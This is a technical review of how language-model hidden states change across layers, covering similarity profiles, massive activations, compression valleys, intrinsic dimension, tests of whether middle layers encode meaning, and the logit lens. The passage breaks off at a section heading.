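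They compared several corrections by testing how well the resulting cosines between words matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising, which subtracts the mean and then divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks also helped in every layer of every model, because ranking ignores how far the largest value exceeds the others. After these corrections, the final layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, although the raw cosines had made them look much worse.

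Standardising gives a dimension that carries only small random variation the same weight as an informative one, so it makes sense to plot the profile with more than one similarity measure. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces the gap between cosine and rank-based measures to dominant dimensions by removing them from nineteen text encoders. If a U appears in the cosine but disappears when ranks replace the raw values, a few large dimensions are the likely cause.

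### When every prompt ends the same way

The choice of prompts can produce the left side of a U on its own. As noted earlier, two prompts that end in the same token have a similarity of 1 before the first layer (slightly less in GPT-2 if they differ in length). The average starting value is therefore

starting similarity = q + (1 − q)s

where q is the proportion of pairs that share a last token and s is the average cosine between the input vectors of different last tokens. If nine pairs in ten end in the same punctuation mark and s is 0.1, the profile starts at 0.91. This number depends on punctuation and the tokenizer, and no part of the model has yet done anything with the questions.

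The curve starts near 1, the highest possible cosine, so almost any change will lower it. Suppose the shared input vector has length 1, and each layer adds a vector that depends on the earlier text, has a squared length of 0.25, and is perpendicular to the input vector and to every other added vector in both prompts. After k layers, the cosine between the two prompts is 1/(1 + 0.25k), which is 0.8 after one layer, 0.5 after four and 0.2 after sixteen. The cosine falls because the added vectors differ between prompts, whether or not they encode meaning. They would differ even in an untrained network with random weights, because attention would still bring in different earlier words.

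For translated prompts, the starting similarity can depend on the final punctuation. Spanish and English questions may end in the same question mark, while a Chinese question usually ends in a full-width question mark, which has its own token. The curve for English and Spanish could therefore start at 1 and the curve for English and Chinese near 0, even if the model processes both pairs alike from the first layer on. Shao and colleagues rely on the opposing trends instead, but these also depend on the starting values, since a curve that starts at 1 can only fall and one that starts near 0 has plenty of room to rise.

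This problem is especially likely with chat models. Their standard prompt format ends each user message with the same few marker tokens, so q is 1 unless the researcher leaves the format out or reads the state at an earlier position. The right side of the curve has a similar problem, because prompts that all call for the same next word push the final states towards the same prediction.

A fair test would use prompts with many different last tokens and average similarity only over pairs whose last tokens differ. It would also run the same prompts through a copy of the model with random weights. If similarity falls in the same way across the early layers of the untrained copy, we don't need concepts to explain the fall in the trained model.

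### The first token and the compression valley

The first token has an even stronger effect on some measures. In many language models, a few values in its state, called massive activations, become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

Massive activations appear suddenly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalisation before the MLP and then the MLP enlarge the first token's state far more than any other token's. The residual stream then carries the enlarged state to later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in six models from four families, a single coordinate of the input to one MLP controls whether that MLP's output becomes massive.

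The enlarged state is also nearly the same for every prompt. In models that put a special beginning-of-sequence token before each text, the first position's state is identical in every prompt at every layer, because the token is always the same and nothing comes before it. Qwen3-4B doesn't use such a token, but Shi and colleagues still found that its first position's state points in almost the same direction whatever the text. Timkey and van Schijndel had found the same in GPT-2, where the average cosine between two first tokens was above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11.

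Massive activations explain a separate U-shaped curve, known as the compression valley, which describes the tokens of a single prompt. Stack the states of all T tokens at one layer as the rows of a table X, and compute its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The square of each singular value gives the amount of the table's total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by the total turns these amounts into shares p₁, p₂, ..., which add up to 1. The entropy of the table is

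H(X) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

This entropy is zero when all the states lie along one line, and reaches its maximum, log r, when they spread evenly over r directions. In many models it drops sharply after the first few layers and recovers towards the end.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a massive first token is enough to cause the drop. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first state and the others, giving longer states more weight. Their Theorem 1 is

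s₁² ≥ M + αR

s₁² is the largest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction, so the total along any particular direction is a lower bound. Along the direction of the first token's state, the first row contributes all of M, and every other row contributes its squared length times its squared cosine with the first. Those other contributions add up to αR, so s₁² is at least M + αR.

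Dividing by the total, M + R, and writing c for M/R gives a lower bound on the share of the leading direction:

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

In a prompt of 100 tokens where the first state has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, M is 10,000, R is 99 and c is about 101. Even if the other states are all perpendicular to the first (α = 0), the leading direction holds at least 101/102, or 99%, of the total. The remaining 1% can't add much entropy, however evenly it is spread. A second bound in the paper limits this table's entropy to 0.14 bits, whereas 100 perpendicular states of equal length would have 6.64 bits. The other 99 states can be equally varied in both cases.

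In practice, the large first token accounts for most of the effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B) on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the first token grew, and the layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. They saw the same pattern on code, ordinary prose and harder mathematics, and in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, though they tested those three on a single prompt.

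Their intervention in Llama-3-8B supports a causal reading. In the first layer, they removed the MLP's contribution to the first token's state and left everything else alone. The first token then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, when it would normally have fallen to 0.02. (The paper's main plots use a normalised entropy, so these values may not be on the same scale as the 6.64 bits above.)

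The intervention also stopped attention sinks from forming. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large part of an attention head's weight for no obvious linguistic reason. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink when the first token gets at least 30% of its attention on average. In the middle layers of the normal Llama model, 85% to 100% of heads had one, and after the intervention none did. The link between sinks and compression is weaker in some other models, where sinks remained after the compression was gone.

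The models also reach this state in different ways. Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B build up the massive state in several stages, so removing one stage shrinks the valley and removing all of them eliminates it. In Gemma 7B, the first token is large from the start, and the valley appears because the other tokens shrink. Near the output of most models, the other tokens grow until the first is less than ten times as large, and the entropy recovers. This recovery mainly reflects a change in relative lengths. Determining whether the other tokens have become more diverse would require recomputing the entropy without the first row.

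### Compressed within a prompt, spread out between prompts

The valley seems to contradict the U-shaped similarity curve. If the states at a middle layer lie almost along one line, it is hard to see how the states for different questions could have low cosine similarity there.

A layer can be in the entropy valley and at the bottom of the U at the same time because the two measurements use different states. The entropy covers all the tokens of one prompt, including the first. The U compares only the last tokens of many prompts, so it leaves out the first token. In the 100-token example, the last states of two prompts could be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, even though 99% of each prompt's total squared length lay along one direction.

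Attention heads put a lot of weight on the first token (the "sink"), but they carry very little of its massive vector to the last position. A head that attends to the sink adds a "value" vector computed from the sink's state, rather than the state itself. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe these value vectors as close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the last token's state.

To test whether different prompts are compressed relative to one another, we need a table with one row per prompt. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) built such tables from the last-token states of up to 20,000 scientific abstracts in each of six fields. They used 11 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and GPT families, including GPT-J and four sizes of GPT-2. At each layer, they counted how many perpendicular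 directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance.

The result depends on the architecture. Only the Llama models need the fewest directions in their middle layers. The GPT and Gemma models are most compressed in their early and final layers. So a valley between prompts is not a general property of transformers, even though Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a valley within a prompt in nearly every model they tried.

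The Llama result is hard to reconcile with Tezuka and Inoue's finding that the last-token states of Llama-3-8B spread over *more* dimensions in the middle layers. The two studies used different texts (abstracts in one, questions in the other) and different thresholds (90% and 95%). The mean could also play a part. Saglam and colleagues describe decomposing the table of states without subtracting the mean, so the component that the states share would count as one of the directions. Wherever that component holds more than 90% of the total squared length, a single direction is enough to meet the threshold, however much the inputs differ. This might explain why the GPT models look most compressed at the ends, where GPT-2's average cosine is also high. Recomputing both sets of counts with and without the mean would show how much of the disagreement comes from it.

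States can have a low average cosine and still lie in only a few dimensions. For example, a thousand states spaced evenly around a circle have an average cosine of almost exactly 0, yet they all lie in two dimensions.

### Averaging over tokens can turn the curve over

Averaging over all of a prompt's tokens brings the first token back into the comparison, where it can push the similarity of unrelated prompts towards 1.

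Take two prompts of 100 tokens. Both have the same massive first state, with squared length M. Let the other states in each prompt be perpendicular to that state and to one another, across both prompts as well as within them, with squared lengths adding up to R. Averaging divides the sum of the states by 100, which doesn't affect the cosine, so we can work with the sums. Their dot product is M, because the first state is all that they share, and each has squared length M + R. The cosine is

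M / (M + R) = c / (c + 1)

The same bound applies to the leading direction's share within a prompt when α is 0. The massive state that compresses each prompt also makes the averages of different prompts similar to the same degree.

Suppose the first token's state grows in length and the others later catch up, as happens in real models. The other 99 states start at length 1, and only the first token's length relative to theirs changes.

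| Depth | First token's length relative to the others | Cosine of last tokens | Cosine of token averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Late | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two prompts share nothing but their first token at any layer, yet the similarity between their averaged vectors traces an arch with a high plateau. If real last-token states traced a U in the same layers, the same model and prompts would produce both curves, and the published curve would depend on which vector the researcher chose.

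Real prompts would show a weaker version of this. If the other 99 states in a prompt all pointed the same way, they would reinforce each other in the sum, and the middle value would be 0.51. A longer prompt also reduces the first token's influence. With 1,000 perpendicular tokens, the middle value would be 0.91.

Tamo and colleagues average over tokens, and their curves have this shape. Both model families they study appear to develop massive activations, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found them in the smaller Bloom 1.7B and Shi and colleagues found them in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen-3-32B the plateau begins at layer 6, close to where the first token's activations jump in size in Qwen3-4B. Part of the plateau could well come from the first token rather than from shared meaning.

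The plateau is lower for Hindi than for Spanish, but the first token could still be raising both. Tokenizers often split Hindi into more pieces, which makes the prompt longer and gives the first token less weight in the average. The simplest check is to leave out the first token and average again.

The problem also occurs in Mamba, a non-transformer model that reads text by updating one running state instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between Mamba's final states for ten unrelated sentences. The figure drops to 0.453 when the comparison uses the average of the model's token outputs instead. Averaging lowers the similarity here, so neither the final state nor the average is always the safer choice.

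### What a sound profile needs

Most of the necessary controls reuse states that the researcher has already recorded. Only new prompts and the untrained model call for extra runs.

- Plot the average squared length of the states next to the cosine, and split it into ‖μ‖² and σ². This shows whether a minimum comes from a smaller shared component or from greater differences between inputs.
- Include pairs that share neither language nor meaning, as a baseline for the other curves.
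- Centre the states using a mean from separate texts, then compare related pairs with unrelated ones. An average over all pairs isn't informative if the same inputs supplied the mean.
- Repeat the measurement with standardised dimensions and with ranks, and list the dimensions that contribute most to the raw cosine at each layer.
- Vary the last token and the likely next token across prompts, and report how often pairs share either one.
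- Show the last-token profile and the token-average profile together, with the first token both in and out of the average. Any other token with massive activations needs the same treatment.
- Run the prompts through an untrained copy of the model, to find out how much of the curve comes from the architecture and the prompts alone.
- Use more than one model family and more than one kind of text, since GPT-2, Llama and Gemma already differ on closely related measures.

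## Do middle layers separate inputs because they encode meaning?

Shao and colleagues attribute the U shape to abstraction. They propose that early layers remove the wording of a text, middle layers represent its content, and late layers turn that content back into words. If so, two questions that are worded alike but ask about different things would have similar states in the early and late layers and less similar states in the middle.

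### What abstraction predicts

The prediction depends on the kind of pair. The earlier example shows how if we replace its two parts, language and meaning, with wording and content, and add a third perpendicular part that all texts share. The common part has length 2 at every layer. The wording part has length 2 near the input and output but 1 in the middle, while the content part has length 1 at both ends and 2 in the middle. Every state then has squared length 9, so the cosine between two texts is the squared length of whatever they share, divided by 9.

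| Pair of texts | Shared besides the common part | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases or translations | Content | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Same wording, different content | Wording | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated texts | Nothing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

As in the earlier example, similarity follows an arch for the first kind of pair and a U for the second. For unrelated texts it stays flat, because the model here replaces wording with an equal amount of content. It would dip in the middle only if the model added more content than the wording it removed. For example, if the content part had length 4 in the middle, the cosine between unrelated texts would be 4/21, or 0.19.

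Shao and colleagues' question pairs are closest to the second row, since both questions in a pair follow the same template. Abstraction therefore predicts the U-shaped similarity they found. But a common part that shrinks and then grows again would also produce that shape, so the case for abstraction depends on separate evidence that content is more prominent in the middle layers.

### How well each layer does on tasks

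If middle layers hold the content of a text, their states should be the most useful for tasks that depend on meaning. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. The language model's weights stay fixed. In some tasks a small classifier learns to sort the vectors into categories, and in others the distances between vectors determine which texts count as similar.

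In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. This held for decoder-only transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), BERT and Mamba.

The middle layers' advantage may reflect a weakness of the last layer more than a strength of their own. Training pushes the last layer towards predicting the next token, which can crowd out other information about the text. Skean and colleagues' results for image models fit this explanation. AIM, which is trained to predict the next piece of an image, peaked in its intermediate layers, while four transformers that aren't (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) kept improving up to the last layer.

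Good task performance also doesn't require states to be far apart. A classifier that checks which coordinate is larger can always distinguish (6, 5) from (5, 6), even though their cosine similarity is 0.98. A layer could therefore be excellent for classification and still have the highest similarity between inputs of any layer.

Skean and colleagues connect the middle layers' strong task performance with the compression valley, arguing that compression discards noise and keeps useful information. In Pythia-410M, measures such as entropy correlate strongly with task scores across layers. But the model has only 24 layers, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate.

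A much larger set of tests also favours layers a little past the middle. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear classifiers on the frozen states of image and language models, taken from several points inside each layer and from its end. For language models, a good fixed choice was the normalised state just before the MLP at 60% of the depth. On average, it gave 86% of the improvement over the last layer that was possible by picking the best state for each model and dataset.

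### Intrinsic dimension

Another kind of evidence comes from the intrinsic dimension of the states, which is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify each state with almost no loss of information. States spaced around a circle lie in two dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle locates each of them.

A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value x with probability 1/xᵈ. With n points, this leads to the estimate

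d ≈ n / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

In two dimensions, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour at least 41% further away than their nearest. In 20 dimensions, the 41% falls to 3.5%. The closer the two distances are, the higher the estimated dimension.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In the largest protein model, the estimate rose to about 32 in the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there until the final layers. The states best reflected abstract categories, such as distant evolutionary relationships between proteins, after the peak, which suggests that representations become more abstract as they contract.

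Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found the opposite in language models. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and recorded the last token's state in five models of about 7 billion parameters. The passages could stop anywhere in a sentence, so they didn't all end in the same punctuation mark. The intrinsic dimension peaked roughly between layers 7 and 20 of 32 in four models, and at layers 17 to 23 in the fifth, OPT-6.7B.

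Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers to test what the states contained. As the dimension rose, the classifiers got worse at telling how long a sentence was or whether it contained a particular word, but better at detecting swapped words, a word that makes no sense in its context, and two events in an implausible order. Accuracy on these last three tests reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak, then stayed fairly constant in later layers. Accuracy at detecting a particular word rose again after the peak.

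This is good evidence that the middle layers contain more abstract information than the early ones. The peak also depends on what the model has learned about language, because shuffling the words kept the dimension low at every layer and an untrained model had no peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Valeriani and colleagues partly because the methods differed. Cheng's team used last-token states and trained classifiers, while Valeriani's team averaged over tokens and checked whether nearest neighbours belonged to the same category.

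The dimension itself is harder to interpret. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if each layer can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor. For example, such a layer can't turn a line into a sheet, though it can flatten a sheet into a line. Almost all common network components have this property, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. A finite vocabulary also rules out a rise in the true dimension, because it allows only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has a true dimension of zero at every layer.

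The estimates therefore describe how distances to near neighbours compare in a sample, not the real number of degrees of freedom. Cheng and colleagues' classifier results don't depend on these estimates, since the classifiers used the states directly.

We could infer little about the U-shape from even a correct estimate of intrinsic dimension. Adding the same vector to every state can change all the cosine similarities, but it doesn't change the distances between states, so the intrinsic dimension stays the same.

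### Texts that share a meaning

A firmer prediction of the abstraction hypothesis is that paraphrases and translations should be most alike in the middle layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested this in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. For example, their sentence "We must carefully observe the rules" has the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care". It also has what they call a syntax twin, "We can barely see the stars", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning.

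The similarity measure was 1 minus Information Imbalance, averaged over both directions, and a component that all the states share doesn't affect it. Similarity between sentences and their paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle and clearly lower again only at the last layer. Translations followed much the same pattern.

To test whether meaning produces this similarity, researchers averaged the states of each sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the component along that average from the states of the sentence and its paraphrase. The similarity between the two fell sharply, mostly in the middle layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect, so much of the similarity in those layers comes from the sentence's particular meaning.

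The middle layers of DeepSeek-V3 evidently add meaning while keeping sentence structure. When Acevedo and colleagues joined the states of the last six tokens end to end, the similarity between syntax twins stayed above 0.7 in every layer, and removing the meaning direction barely changed it.

The semantic hub hypothesis of Wu and colleagues applies the same idea across languages, proposing that texts with the same meaning pass through a shared space in the middle layers, whatever language they are in. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained four 24-layer models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on English and Finnish, two very different languages. Translated sentence pairs made up between 0% and 5% of the training text.

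For each neuron, they measured how well its activation predicted whether a sentence was English or Finnish. The best predictors were mainly in the first and last few layers. Neurons that barely predicted the language were most common in layers 14 and 15, where they made up nearly 60% of the neurons. But such a neuron doesn't necessarily represent meaning. It might respond to sentence length, for example, or hardly respond at all.

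Better evidence comes from measuring how strongly the English and Finnish states vary together, even if they are represented in different coordinates. The score rose to about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above the scores for an untrained model and for shuffled sentence pairs. The model trained without translated pairs scored about as high as the others, so the shared structure doesn't require training on translations.

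Leino and Tiedemann also plotted pairs of sentences that share neither language nor meaning, which Shao and colleagues left out. The average cosine similarity for translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high and fell sharply after layer 22. The curve for randomly paired Finnish and English sentences followed the same pattern at a lower level. The similarity of unrelated texts therefore rose in the middle layers and fell in the late ones, whereas in the example at the start of this section it stays flat or dips in the middle.

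A growing common part would explain this arch. The states are averages over tokens, so the common part could be the first token's massive state. The result therefore doesn't refute a U in last-token states. But the arch for translations comes partly from a rise in similarity between all inputs, whether or not they are translations.

### Same words, different meaning

Most of these tests compare texts that differ in both wording and meaning, or in wording alone. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, set the two against each other. Each test has three texts:

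- **Anchor:** "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- **Paraphrase:** "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- **Distractor:** "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the anchor and paraphrase are closer together than any pair that includes the distractor:

d(anchor, paraphrase) < min[d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)]

The distances are between states scaled to length 1, so a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time. A component common to all three texts raises all three cosines, so it affects this comparison less than it affects the height of a similarity profile.

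Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 sets of image captions like the one above and 125,000 sets built from factual prompts. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models trained to produce text embeddings. If middle layers encode meaning and discard wording, the pass rate should be highest there.

When states are averaged over tokens, the pass rate often falls in the middle layers and then recovers. For last-token states, it usually stays flat or rises only slowly in those layers. The models separate paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in later layers, and even there they often fail on the captions. The embedding models almost always pass on the factual prompts, where the distractor names a different person or place. They pass much less often when only an attribute (such as a colour) or a relation (such as inside or outside)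 changes.

#### Recovering the words

The team also checked how much of the wording remains. Their token-identity probe predicts the input token at a position from the model's state there. At each layer, it applies a trained linear map plus a constant vector to the state, then compares the result with every token's input vector by cosine similarity. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The probe does very well in the earliest layers and worst around mid-depth. Its performance partly recovers later, then declines again near the output. Performance on Cheng and colleagues' word test also fell and recovered, although that test used a different kind of classifier and only the last token's state. Together, the results support the claim that wording becomes less accessible in the middle layers.

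Information that is less accessible to the probe may still be present in the layer. The probe's linear map has millions of adjustable weights but typically trains on only about 150,000 tokens, from 3,000 passages of 50 tokens each. Training starts with a map that leaves the state unchanged. The probe therefore has an advantage where states still resemble input vectors, and it could fail in a layer that stores the same information in another form.

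#### Looking for a gain in meaning

Rizwan and colleagues ran MTEB tasks on every layer to test whether the middle layers replace wording with meaning. If those layers did, scores on semantic tasks should rise as token identity becomes harder to recover. Scores on classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and judging whether two texts match improve through the early layers, fall in the middle and recover near the output. Scores on reranking, which means ordering a short list of candidate texts by relevance, stay about constant. Clustering scores tend to improve with depth, though noisily.

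Similarity dips at about 40% to 60% of the depth, where token identity is also hard to recover and the pass rate on the three-text test is low. These layers therefore lose information about wording without getting better at representing meaning, which is the most direct evidence against the abstraction explanation.

Grammar may partly explain why shared words mislead a model most in the layers where those words are hardest to recover. A distractor usually keeps the anchor's sentence structure as well as most of its words, while the paraphrase often changes both. Acevedo and colleagues found that states reflect sentence structure throughout DeepSeek-V3. If the same is true of the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, the anchor and distractor could stay close together even in layers where the individual words are hard to recover.

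#### Is the sag an effect of averaging?

Some of the sag could come from averaging over tokens. Suppose the anchor, the paraphrase and the distractor all begin with the same massive state of length 100. Every other token has a state of length 1, at right angles to the massive state, that points in the direction of its text's meaning. The anchor and the distractor each have ten such tokens, and the cosine between their meaning directions is 0.95. The paraphrase has the same meaning direction as the anchor but has fourteen such tokens.

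Without the first token, the anchor and the paraphrase point in the same direction, so the layer passes. With the first token included, their cosine is 0.9992, while the cosine between the anchor and the distractor is 0.9995. The layer fails only because the paraphrase is longer. Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages over every token, including the first, which could lower the pass rate wherever the first token's vector is very large.

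Averaging can't easily explain the drop in classification accuracy in the middle layers, because a linear classifier can learn to ignore the first token's direction. Two results for Gemma 3 also avoid the problem. Rizwan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which sense of a word a text uses from that word's state alone, without averaging. Accuracy again fell at intermediate depths and partly recovered. Acevedo and colleagues used only the last three tokens of each sentence and found that paraphrase similarity in Gemma3-12b rises early and then dips. They didn't see a similar dip in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, so the effect may be stronger in some model families than in others.

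### Do the two benchmark studies conflict?

Skean and colleagues find strong intermediate layers, and Rizwan and colleagues find weak ones, using the same benchmark. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Skean and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT, LLM2Vec | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B |
| Tasks | 32, with no retrieval | A smaller selection, including retrieval |
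| Best layer | Often near mid-depth | Usually among the last few, but not always the final one |

Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "intermediate". Skean and colleagues say that intermediate layers beat the final layer, but they count every layer before the last as intermediate. A model whose best layer is at 90% of its depth fits both their claim and Rizwan and colleagues' results. Both teams agree that the final layer is often not the best choice.

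The two studies' results do differ for the layers around 50% depth. The choice of tasks could explain some of the difference. Ten of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks are clustering or reranking, the two categories in which Rizwan and colleagues find no sag, and averaging over all the tasks would make a sag in the others look shallower. But the other 22 tasks belong to categories where Rizwan and colleagues do find a sag, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

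The difference in models may matter more. Skean and colleagues' detailed account of why mid-depth layers do well rests largely on Pythia-410M, which is much smaller than any model Rizwan and colleagues studied. The two sets of models don't overlap, although both include members of the Llama 3 family. Pooling is another possible cause. For the benchmark, Rizwan and colleagues averaged over tokens in the general-purpose models and used the last token in the embedding models. In the embedding models, scores stay level or rise slowly at mid-depth and then climb sharply in the late layers, so there is less of a valley.

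Odonnat and colleagues' results give the middle layers limited support. They recommend a depth of 60%, which is at the edge of the sag and would be a poor choice if there were a deep valley there. But they tested only classification, and they left special tokens (such as a beginning-of-sequence marker) out of the average. They also used the normalised state inside the layer, where no single token can dominate the average just because its vector is long. The same point in the network might look much worse in an ordinary average of the residual stream.

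Rizwan and colleagues also question the proposed link between compression and meaning. In most of their models, the sag occurs where entropy is lowest and starts to recover, which is where Skean and colleagues would expect the best states. They see a similar sag in a model with full attention (every token can attend to every other), where entropy stays roughly constant with depth. Compression therefore doesn't reliably indicate good semantic states, and bad ones can occur without it.

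### How much of the minimum does abstraction explain?

The idea that middle layers encode meaning explains the arch-shaped similarity curve for paraphrases and translations better than it explains the U-shaped curve. Texts with the same meaning still match best in the middle layers under measures that ignore a common component, and removing a sentence's meaning direction weakens the match there. The balance between wording and meaning clearly changes with depth.

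The U-shaped curve describes similarity between different questions, and the evidence that the middle layers separate these by meaning is much weaker. Shao and colleagues' paired questions share a template, so they resemble an anchor and its distractor in Rizwan and colleagues' test more than they resemble two random texts. If the middle layers separated such questions by meaning, we would expect them to do well on that test, but they are among the weakest layers on it.

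Similarity can follow a U shape even if the middle layers score poorly on that test. Suppose the cosine between an anchor and its distractor falls from 0.9 in the early layers to 0.5 in the middle, while the cosine between the anchor and its paraphrase falls to 0.4. Similarity between texts with different meanings would dip in the middle, but the distractor would be closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is. The middle layers would then separate texts without sorting them by meaning.

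Abstraction is therefore at most a partial explanation of the minimum. It may contribute more in models such as DeepSeek-V3, where paraphrases match well throughout the middle layers, than in Gemma 3, where the match weakens after an early peak. Neither of the two models in which Shao and colleagues found the U has been tested by comparing paraphrases with distractors.

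## What do the logit lens and tuned lens show about intermediate states?

Lenses are better suited than similarity profiles to showing which words, if any, a hidden state predicts, because similarity profiles only compare hidden states with each other. A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and researchers follow those probabilities from layer to layer.

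### How the logit lens works

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the logit lens at layer 10 takes the hidden state at "is" after that layer, skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the model's last steps: the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and softmax. With W for the unembedding matrix:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

After the last layer, this is exactly the model's own output. At an earlier layer, the model's output also depends on everything the remaining layers add:

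model output = softmax(W · norm(h + all later additions))

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The result is easy to interpret if those layers mostly strengthen a prediction already in the intermediate state, but it can be meaningless if they change how the state represents that prediction.

### What GPT-2 showed in 2020

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. After "an aut", the top token was first "oreceptor" and, in later layers, the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was first "million" and finally a comma (the abstract has "billion"). After "GPT-3, an", earlier layers favoured "enormous" and "massive".

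These early tokens are mostly wrong, but they fit the grammar and often the topic. Predictions usually started as nonsense in the very early layers, then became plausible words, and then improved. The model's final choice usually ranked near the top by the middle layers.

Some predictions came much later. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers, even though the model only had to repeat a phrase that had just appeared in the text.

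Before GPT-2's first layer, the logit lens mostly returns the token just read, because the model uses the same matrix for input and output. After layer 1, the input token almost never ranks first. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a U-shaped pattern in which the states gradually change from resembling the input to resembling the output.

To compare whole distributions, the post used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

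KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v, and the result is in bits. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. By this measure, the readout after layer 1 was already closer to the final output than to the input.

KL divergence isn't a distance, though, because swapping p and q changes the result. Measuring from the input instead, as readers suggested, made the jump at the first layer much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" kept an especially high rank. A token's vector can therefore remain in the state after the token loses first place, because larger additions can push the token down the list.

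### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens gave much worse results on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By then nostalgebraist had tried including the model's last layer in the lens, but this helped only partly.

In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token. The opposite happened in GPT-2, so the sudden disappearance of the input token is not a general property of transformers.

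Newer models also differ from each other. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to two models that take speech as input. Accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni but stayed at zero in Kimi-Audio until layer 19. It approached 100% near the output in both models.

The logit lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once using the lens and once using the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the averages of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

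Bias in a lens makes it risky to treat its readouts as a record of what the model "believes" at each layer, as nostalgebraist does. A rational person who could predict which way their beliefs would move would already have changed them, so a predictable shift in the readouts may not be a change in belief. If a lens always gives "the" too little probability in the middle layers, the word's later rise in probability may only reflect the lens becoming more accurate.

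### A readable axis and a rotated one

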